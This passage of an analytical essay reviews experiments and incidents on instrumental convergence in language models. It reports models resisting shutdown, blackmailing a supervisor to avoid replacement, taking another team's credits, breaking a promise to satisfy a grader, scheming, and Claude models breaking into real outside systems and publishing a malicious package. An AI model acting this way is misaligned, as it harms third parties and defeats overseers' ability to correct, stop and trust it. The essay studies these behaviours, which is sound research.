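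The proposed advantage of valuing intelligence directly is that the agent would not have to work to preserve a narrow goal. A paperclip maximizer would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changed, and keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training. It would also have to resist changes that made its motives more adaptive.

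As the essay acknowledges, a paperclip maximizer can still improve its intelligence in order to make more paperclips, so the argument depends on how large its disadvantage is and how long the competition lasts. Suppose agents that value intelligence directly start out outnumbered 100 to 1 by paperclip maximizers but grow 1 percent faster per round of competition. They would need about 460 rounds to catch up. If a paperclip maximizer gained control of everything before then, the competition would end.

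The essay treats this possibility as the main crux. It replies that the winner would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. That is a good reason to expect the winner to stay intelligent, but a much weaker reason to expect it to value intelligence for its own sake, because it could use intelligence to protect its paperclips.

The essay also uses people as evidence. Evolution gave humans drives such as exploring the next valley and seeking status, and people went on to build rockets and study mathematics. The example supports the claim that goals can change a great deal as intelligence grows, but it doesn't show that they change toward intelligence itself, since people also use their intelligence to get better food and entertainment. One commenter pointed out that ants are very successful without much intelligence, and suggested that large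 numbers of simple, fast-changing AI agents might outcompete smarter ones.

If the essay is right, observers could predict that surviving agents would seek capability and options, even without knowing the agents' original goals. But the prediction would work because selection had given the agents a fairly definite terminal goal. They would behave differently from agents that want resources only as a means. Like the chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, they might keep gathering resources after those resources stopped being useful for anything else.

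*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also rejects the idea of an agent with one overriding goal, but expects less predictable behavior. It argues that an agent obsessed with paperclips could succeed only in a very small niche, and that an agent acting on several values has to make trade-offs, compromise or choose at random. It adds that language models learn from texts that express many different human goals. On this view, selection could favor agents that leave some conflicts between their values unresolved.

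The two views differ about what would happen to an agent that could modify itself. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists several findings that would count against its view. One would be self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals without drifting toward a general desire for more options. Another would be agents with narrow goals that routinely beat agents optimized for intelligence in complex environments.

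## Experiments and incidents involving language models

If instrumental convergence made behavior predictable, a capable model would do the same thing in a given situation whatever its goal was. Researchers could test this directly by changing only the model's goal between runs and checking whether its behavior stayed the same. For example, they could announce a shutdown to a model that is translating a novel in some runs, repairing a computer program in others, and planning a wedding in the rest. If the model tried to stay on in 90 percent of the runs with each task, an observer could predict its behavior without knowing the task. The observer would need to know the task if the model tried to stay on in 90 percent of the programming runs and none of the others.

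Researchers also need to check whether the model treats staying on as a means to its goal. They can keep the goal the same but make staying on useless, for example by announcing the shutdown after the model has finished its work. A model that still resists may value staying on for its own sake, or may have learned a habit of resisting. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a small grid had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. It succeeded every time, but objects that looked useful but served no purpose, such as a key with no door to open, also influenced its behavior.

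A task that researchers assign may not be the model's terminal goal. A model could translate a novel, write a program and plan a wedding in separate runs, all with the terminal goal of following instructions. If it also obeys an instruction to shut down, we learn little about agents whose only terminal goal is to translate a novel or plan a wedding.

### Agents at work

Most of the 2026 tests on recent models give them ordinary computer work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or submitting analyses before a machine shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or interfering with the control that would shut down the machine. The researchers wrote eight versions of each task and ran each version three times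 with every model, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17 percent of their runs, compared with 2 percent for the other eight models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the results for seven of the eight versions, each with 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
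|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical and existence is at stake | 3 |
| Rules are vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure doesn't work | 37 |

When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models took it in 17 runs, but in only 1 when it was made useless. This is good evidence that they usually took it as a means to complete the task. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

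Disabling the official procedure had the largest effect, but even then the models did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and they usually left the task unfinished. In one run with the procedure disabled, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to cover a budget shortfall, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and stopped. An observer who knew the goal and knew that only the shortcut would achieve it would still usually have been wrong to predict that a model would take it. Some models may have failed to find the shortcut, since disabling the procedure made the task harder as well as making the shortcut more tempting.

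The seven tasks differ in their tools, rules and shortcuts as well as their goals. Three of them produced 73 of the 86 cases, and we can't tell whether the goals or the other differences were responsible. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore say that their evidence does not by itself establish convergence across final goals.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether threatening a model's survival changes its behavior. In each run, a model worked as a system administrator and did ten tasks in a row on the same machine. In half of the runs, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. In half of the runs with this warning and half of those without it, the instructions said that someone would review the model's work for shortcuts. Seven models did 40 runs each, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

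An AI judge looked for power-seeking, which the researchers defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8 percent, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The judge flagged 14 of the 700 tasks that had neither message and 7 of the 700 that had only the threat. These counts are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking, but there is no sign in them that the threat increased it.

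The threat did make Claude Opus 4.6 go back more often to fix tasks it had failed earlier, and the model openly said it was doing so to get above 70 percent. This was a harmless means of staying on. An observer who correctly guessed that the model would try to survive could still have been wrong to expect it to seek power.

The low rate also excludes refusals to abandon a task, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately as resistance to a change of goal. Partway through a run, they sent the model a security alert with an instruction to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, usually because it took them for attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. The researchers also used the same ten tasks in the same order every time and allowed at most 25 turns for each, which left little time for extra resources to become useful.

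### Shutdown requests across many tasks

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, came closer to varying the goal while keeping the rest fixed. They took records of AI agents working on 150 tasks: 50 software repairs, 50 command-line tasks and 50 sessions with real developers. They inserted a shutdown request at ten points in each record, worded it in six ways, and gave the modified records to seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. Before responding, the models could check whether the request came from an authorized operator.

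The seven models failed to comply with the instruction to stop in 0.8 percent of the tests with software repairs, 3.6 percent of those with command-line tasks and 1.4 percent of those with developers' sessions. Four of them, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, failed in at most 1.1 percent of tests in the first two settings and complied every time in the third. Their behavior was therefore easy to predict across 150 different tasks, and the instruction to stop was the best predictor, but they did the opposite of what the argument for self-preservation would suggest.

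Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B was less consistent. It failed to comply in 0.9 percent of the software-repair tests and 11.7 percent of the command-line tests. In the command-line tests, its failure rate fell from 21.6 percent when the request came early in the record to 2.9 percent when it came late. In the software-repair tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6 percent for early requests to 6.1 percent for late ones. To predict the failure rate, an observer would therefore need to know the model, the kind of task and how far the work had gone.

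Biyani and colleagues also ran a version in which the models could not check the request. In the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate was 47.5 percent without the check, and Claude Fable 5's was 23 percent, compared with zero when it could check. Models have good reason to be suspicious, because anyone could write "stop" in a file. When the researchers hid unauthorized shutdown requests in the data, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Claude Fable 5 in one.

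Doubt about the request doesn't explain every refusal. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. In about a quarter of all failures in those sessions, the model said that the task took priority. This reasoning fits the argument for instrumental convergence, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

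A model can fail to stop without trying to survive. In the version without a check, the model neither stopped nor refused in 77 percent of the failures. In most of these cases, it kept working and did nothing to prevent a shutdown. The tests with software repairs and command-line tasks used recorded histories and never executed the models' commands, so they measured a model's next response, not what it would have done over the following hours.

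### Palisade's tests and the ambiguity reply

The best-known shutdown experiments come from the AI safety organization Palisade Research. As Thorstad describes them, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a total of more than 100,000 trials.

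These rates are high enough to make the behavior look clear-cut, but they changed sharply with the wording. When the user's instructions told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instructions added that the models should comply even if they could not finish the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction had priority over every other lowered its rate to 2 percent.

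Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear enough which mattered more. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that the shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, all three complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them.

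The researchers also tested the case in which staying on was useless, by asking for the shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers. Again, all three models complied every time. If the models had a strong desire to survive for its own sake, some should have resisted here too.

This is convincing evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, but it does not rule out the instrumental explanation. A model that stays on to finish its math problems and does not resist shutting down afterwards is treating survival as a means. Ambiguous instructions may explain why the model put the task ahead of the shutdown instruction, and the usefulness of staying on may explain why it then avoided shutdown. Gemini's reasoning also suggested a third explanation, since it often raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

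A model could predictably resist shutdown without a lasting survival drive if it started each session with a new task and worked out that staying on would help. Palisade's tests don't show whether models do this, because the task was always to solve math problems. Thorstad adds that the models had no reason to think resisting would cause any serious harm, and that clear instructions worked on nearly all of them. He concludes that the tests provide little evidence of what a model would do if staying on would lead to a catastrophe.

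### Changing the goal and the threat

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues varied both the assigned goal and the threat of replacement. In one scenario, as summarized by Thorstad, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

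In another version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and left the planned replacement as their only conflict with the company. According to the emails, the new model would have exactly the same goals as the old one. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. This result comes closer than Palisade's tests to showing that the behavior doesn't depend on the goal.

The models' attempts to prevent their replacement were harder to explain as a means to an end when the emails said the new system would have the same goals. Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little if another will keep pursuing its goal, so a model that believed the emails should have had little reason to prevent the replacement. Some models doubted that the new system would have the same goals. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or reasoned that they had served the company well and that shutting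 them down must be bad for the company. Lynch and colleagues suspected a combination of causes.

Role-play is another possible cause. The scenario includes a threat, a secret and a deadline, as a thriller would, and a model trained on many thrillers may continue the story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the models' behavior in this study also varied with how strongly the researchers suggested to them that they were in a test. Because the researchers built the scenario to make blackmail an obvious option, the rate of blackmail in it can't be used to estimate how often models meet such a situation or what they usually do in it.

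Assigning a model a goal can have a large effect by itself. *SchemeArena* (2026) reports that four models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) schemed in 22 to 32 percent of tests without an explicit long-term goal, and in 74 to 81 percent with one. The goal apparently made their behavior both more dangerous and easier to predict. But this comparison doesn't show convergence, which would require similar rates across goals that had little in common.

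Some studies assign survival as the goal. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) ran 570 simulations in which the instructions gave each agent the primary goal of surviving for 13 rounds. An agent that tries to survive is therefore following its instructions, so its behavior can show what it would do to survive, but not whether it would have adopted survival as a means to something else.

### Judging what models write

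InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, has 76 scenarios that test models for six categories of instrumental behavior, including evading shutdown, copying themselves and hiding unwanted behavior. A model responds to each scenario, and another model judges whether the response shows the behavior. The score is the percentage of responses that do.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on 16 successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think to test whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The score was 25 percent (19 of 76 scenarios) before preference training and reinforcement learning. It rose to 46 percent (35 scenarios) after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 percent (9 scenarios) in the final model.

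The decline is more reliable than the peak. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 88 percent of the final model's responses but only 55 percent at the peak, little better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. If the decline is real, more optimization does not always lead to more instrumental behavior. The training rewarded correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, where gaining resources or avoiding shutdown may not have helped.

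Wording can change the score far more than this. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short passages to the end of every scenario. One told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Qwen3-30B Instruct scored 82 percent with the first passage and 3 percent with the second.

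The scenarios were the same in both cases, so no one could have predicted the model's responses from the situation alone. But besides changing the goal, the passages told the model which means to use or avoid, so a score of 82 percent may reflect obedience more than convergence. The benchmark also measures only what a model writes, such as an answer about how an imaginary AI might avoid shutdown, and not whether the model itself avoids shutdown.

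### Seeking reward

Pursuing reward could be useful to a model during training whatever its other goals, and van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that varied training favors pursuing it. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that does good work because its developers want it will look the same as one that does it because the grader rewards it.

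In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were following the grader or the users by changing what the models believed each preferred. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run without safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones. For another, they said the reverse. If each copy uses the style it thinks the grader prefers, it is following the grader and not the users.

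The researchers made 36 such copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, or between either and an invented European law, the results changed little over the run. The researchers therefore think the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general.

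Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could not complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

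Training made the model much more predictable to someone who knows what it believes about the grader. That person could correctly predict the late version's choice about nine times in ten. Someone who thought the two beliefs equally likely would expect the model to break the promise 48 percent of the time, and could do no better than guess. The situation was the same in both cases, so the greater accuracy came from knowing what the model thought would earn reward.

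This is evidence that the late version pursues reward in such tasks, but it doesn't show why. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. Their test gives the same result either way. The two kinds of model could behave very differently without a grader, because a model that wanted approval only as protection would no longer need it.

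The effect grew clearly over training in short programming problems and in the test with the promise, but the evidence was mixed in two other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested.

### Models that entered real systems

Since July 2026, AI companies have disclosed cases outside simulations in which models went further than anyone intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents involving different Claude models. In each, the model was doing a common kind of security test, in which it had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents took place over seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

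Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model needed an account to publish there, and an email address to get the account. It treated a phone number as necessary for getting the email address, so it looked for money to pay for a number. Money is on almost every list of convergent instrumental goals. Here the model sought it as one step in a long chain toward the hidden information, and stopped looking once it found another way to get an email address.

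Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one in its task. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was working on a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realized that it wasn't. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

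Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. A model with a general drive for access would probably not have tried to abort its task or stopped when it learned that its targets were real. The evidence better fits recklessness in pursuit of an assigned goal. It also fits what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

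Breaking into a computer was part of the task in every incident, so the incidents can't show that models with unrelated goals would do the same. Someone who knew the task could have guessed that the model would look for ways into other systems, which would have been much harder to guess knowing only that the model was capable and had an internet connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate incident, also during a security test, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose.

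Anthropic reran the models from various points in the transcripts of three incidents after changing some of the evidence. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued even when there were clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model had stopped in the original run but continued in most of the new ones, so the original run was not representative of its usual behavior.

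Behavior also varied between models in the same situation. In a simulated version of the task, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. All three had the same assigned task and opportunities, so the difference must come from the models themselves, perhaps from changes in their training. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation.

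Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for real systems from the incident reports. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which included six of the seven runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Those six runs are about 0.004 percent of the total, but most of the runs reviewed may never have given the model a real system to attack or a reason to attack one. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious, but it also included many runs in which such an incident could not have happened. Using the incidents to make a prediction would require counting the runs in which a model had both the opportunity and a reason to attack an outside system but did not.

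## Measurements of how definite the goals of language models are

In most of the experiments on shutdown and rule-breaking, researchers assigned the model's goal, so the results don't show whether language models have definite goals of their own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a utility function could account for their choices.

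### Choices between described outcomes

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question offered two outcomes as options A and B, and the model had to answer with one letter. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

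They did not expect perfect consistency, so they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both variances are 0.5, for example, the model picks x 84 percent of the time when the means differ by 1, and 98 percent of the time when they differ by 2.

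Larger models picked the same outcome more consistently when the researchers repeated a question. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes were circular, compared with the 25 percent expected if a model chose at random. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and predicted them more accurately for larger models.

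These are good signs of a definite ranking, but they don't show what the ranking is based on. A model that always picked the shorter description would never have a circular preference, and utilities based on length would predict its choices perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues tested for such explanations by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing the question and relabeling the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions, which makes such explanations less likely.

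Two wordings can produce highly correlated utilities and still order many pairs of options differently. If the utilities under the two wordings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, about 10 percent of all pairs come out in the opposite order, mostly pairs with similar utilities. With a correlation of 0.99, between 4 and 5 percent do. Someone who measured a model's preferences with one wording could therefore predict its choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact under another wording, but might be wrong about its choice between a kayak and a horse.

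### When the order decides

The order of the options can change a model's answer. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A, the first option, in both orders. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B when it had no strong preference.

Mazeika and colleagues think that models express indifference by picking a fixed letter when they have to choose. They averaged the answers over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into an even split, and the utility model then fitted many models' choices much better. The better fit supports their explanation, but averaging also removes useful information. Someone who knows the order can predict with certainty that GPT-4o will pick the first option, while someone who knows only the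 averaged utilities has to guess.

The example also doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car or has no settled preference between them. If it were indifferent, it should pick $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it kept answering A for every amount from $2,000 to $5,000, the comparison would be unsettled over that range, as with an indeterminate goal. The example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, so it can't distinguish the two. The Thurstonian model can't either, because it places every outcome on a single scale and treats the remaining inconsistency as noise.

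### Stated preferences about means, power and change

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others, using 20 scenarios, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. Suppose working hard gives someone a 70 percent chance of promotion and taking it easy gives a 20 percent chance. If promotion is worth 10 and no promotion is worth 0, working hard should be worth 7 and taking it easy 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

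Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models moderately preferred power that didn't involve coercion, but more capable models didn't prefer it more strongly, and they were generally more opposed to coercive power. These results suggest that greater capability doesn't always lead models to value power. More capable models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which fits Bostrom's argument for goal preservation. The researchers note that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

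A model's stated preferences are an imperfect guide even to its other answers. The researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little more than 60 percent of the time, far more often than if they had picked at random.

Larger models also had more similar utilities, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. This could make a new model's choices easier to predict from those of existing models. But such predictions would rely on the models having similar terminal goals, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to make behavior predictable even when terminal goals differ.

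GPT-4o's preferences about money suggest one way a goal could change over time. It chose between $1,000 now and various amounts delayed by up to five years, and its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly with delay. Suppose an agent divides the value of any sum by 1 + 0.1n if it has to wait n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at $923. But if both payments are delayed by another two years, it values them at $294 and $324, so it plans to wait for the larger one. Two years later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. A constant discount factor γ, as used in a Markov decision process, never causes such reversals. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the smaller sum immediately, so they did not test whether GPT-4o would reverse its choice.

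### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail at tasks. A model might fail because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because it is a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. To tell these apart, the researchers gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

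error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results spread around their average. The researchers define error-incoherence as total variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, like an agent in CoinRun that always runs to the end of the level instead of to the coin. It is 1 if the average result is correct, so all the error comes from variance.

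For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed. Suppose there is one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code passes in half of the attempts, the error is 0.5, the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 0.25, so the error-incoherence is 50 percent. If it passes in 90 percent of attempts, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90 percent.

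The second model has higher error-incoherence even though its results vary less and are easier to predict. An observer who always predicts a pass would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the first model. Error-incoherence describes only the composition of a model's errors, so a high value doesn't mean the model's behavior as a whole is unpredictable.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

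Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming, and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. These tasks also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Errors were again less consistent in longer attempts, although these succeeded about as often as shorter ones.

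Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

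Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent, as statistical theory predicts. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging ten independent attempts reduces the variance to 0.03 and doesn't change the bias, so error-incoherence falls to 23 percent. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

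Some safety questions had no correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the meaning of the responses varied. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. An observer who read only one response could easily have concluded that the model had a settled attitude to shutdown, but it would not have expressed the same attitude in its next response.

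Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. They expect such failures to look more like industrial accidents than like determined efforts to achieve something nobody wanted.

### Variance without aimlessness

Critics dispute both the findings and what they imply about goals. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of reasoning length may come from the questions. A longer argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible, so longer attempts might lead to more varied answers whatever model is reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The cause may not matter much for prediction, because longer reasoning would go with more varied errors either way, but it matters a great deal for whether the variation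 is evidence about the model's goals.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argues that the evidence about model size is mixed and leans towards larger models making more consistent errors. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the relationship with size is complex but the effect of task length is extremely robust. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

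RobertM also points out that a model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would have an error-incoherence close to 1, but would almost always achieve its goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would still be reassuring, because any unintended goals the model pursued would vary from one occasion to another.

That reply would not apply to a model that hid its goal during testing. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a scheming model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. But this bias would appear only when the model acted on its goal. If it tried its best on every test question, it would make only ordinary mistakes, and its errors could be as inconsistent as those of a model with no hidden goal.

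Varied behavior can also be the best way to achieve a definite goal. A commenter on RobertM's post gave the example of games in which the best strategy is random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move with probability one third and always wants to win. This doesn't undermine results on questions with one correct answer, where choosing at random has no advantage. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the same measure that an unpredictable agent in a negotiation or cyberattack had no goal.

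A model might also have a different goal in each run and pursue each one consistently. One of the paper's authors acknowledged in the comments that they did not study consistency within a single run, which is a separate property. If a model with a new goal in each run always began by copying itself to another computer, because that helps with all of its goals, its final results would vary widely but an observer could predict its first step with certainty. Another commenter doubted that such a model could stay competent over long tasks, because it might adopt a new goal whenever it lost track of its earlier work.

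### Why both studies can be right

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models behave more like agents with a definite utility function, while Hägele and colleagues found that capable models often fail in inconsistent ways. These findings are compatible because an agent can have clear preferences and still make unpredictable mistakes. For example, an amateur chess player may always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and still lose every game through a different mistake.

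In the first study, a model only had to say which outcome it preferred, and the researchers averaged its repeated answers. In the second, it had to produce a correct result, often after long reasoning, and the researchers measured how much its attempts differed. Short answers were the most consistent in the second study, which fits the orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found in one-letter answers.

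The first study is therefore mostly relevant to unknown and indeterminate goals. It gives observers a way to discover a ranking they don't know, and close choices like the one between $3,000 and a car show where that ranking may be unsettled. The second is mostly relevant to changeable goals, because a goal that varied from run to run would produce variance. However, a lack of skill would also produce variance, and the measure can't distinguish between these causes. Both studies also used models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

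### Training that changes behavior only in some contexts

Developers can change a model's stated preferences quite easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on new questions, but these had the same form as the training questions.

There is reason to doubt that such changes usually extend much further. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His team now concentrates on problems with current models, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves observers with less evidence of what a model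 was trying to do.

If training changes a model's character only in some contexts, the model has a changeable goal. Someone who found that a model accepted correction in thousands of conversations could predict that it would do so in the next one, but would have much less reason to expect this when the model was working alone on a long programming task. Observing more conversations would not help much, because the uncertainty is about how the model behaves elsewhere.

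### Complex minds and convergent means

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei used the complexity of models to argue against confident predictions of power-seeking. The essay was mainly a warning about the dangers of AI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. But Amodei rejected the view that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity, which he thought mistook a vague argument about incentives for a proof.

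He objected in particular to a hidden assumption that an AI system will pursue a single narrow goal and choose every action for its consequences. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex, and cited work on introspection and on the personas that models can adopt. He added that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat arguments about the systems' behavior prove wrong.

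Complexity can make a model's goal hard to specify in different ways. If the model has many values and gives each a fixed weight, its goal is definite but difficult for an observer to learn. If it has no settled way to trade off its values, its goal is indeterminate. If it adopts different personas in different contexts, its goal is changeable. Amodei's argument gives reason to doubt predictions that assume one simple goal, but it doesn't show which of these descriptions fits current models.

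Defenders of the convergence argument reply that gaining resources is useful because of how the world works, whatever kind of mind does the planning, so the argument never depended on single-mindedness. They add that an AI that never used such means would be less powerful than one that did, and somebody could build the more powerful one.

As the first part of this reply says, an agent with ten goals may have more uses for computing power than an agent with one, but it may also have more reasons not to take it. Suppose taking extra computing power without permission would add 2 units of value under each of nine goals and subtract 30 under a tenth, which is to respect people's decisions. An agent that adds up the values would refuse, because the total is −12. So convergence can occur in agents with many goals, but only if no other goal outweighs the advantage.

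The point about stronger systems concerns which AI systems people will eventually build, or which will win a competition. It could be true even if every current model were harmless, so an observer can't use it to predict what a particular model will do.

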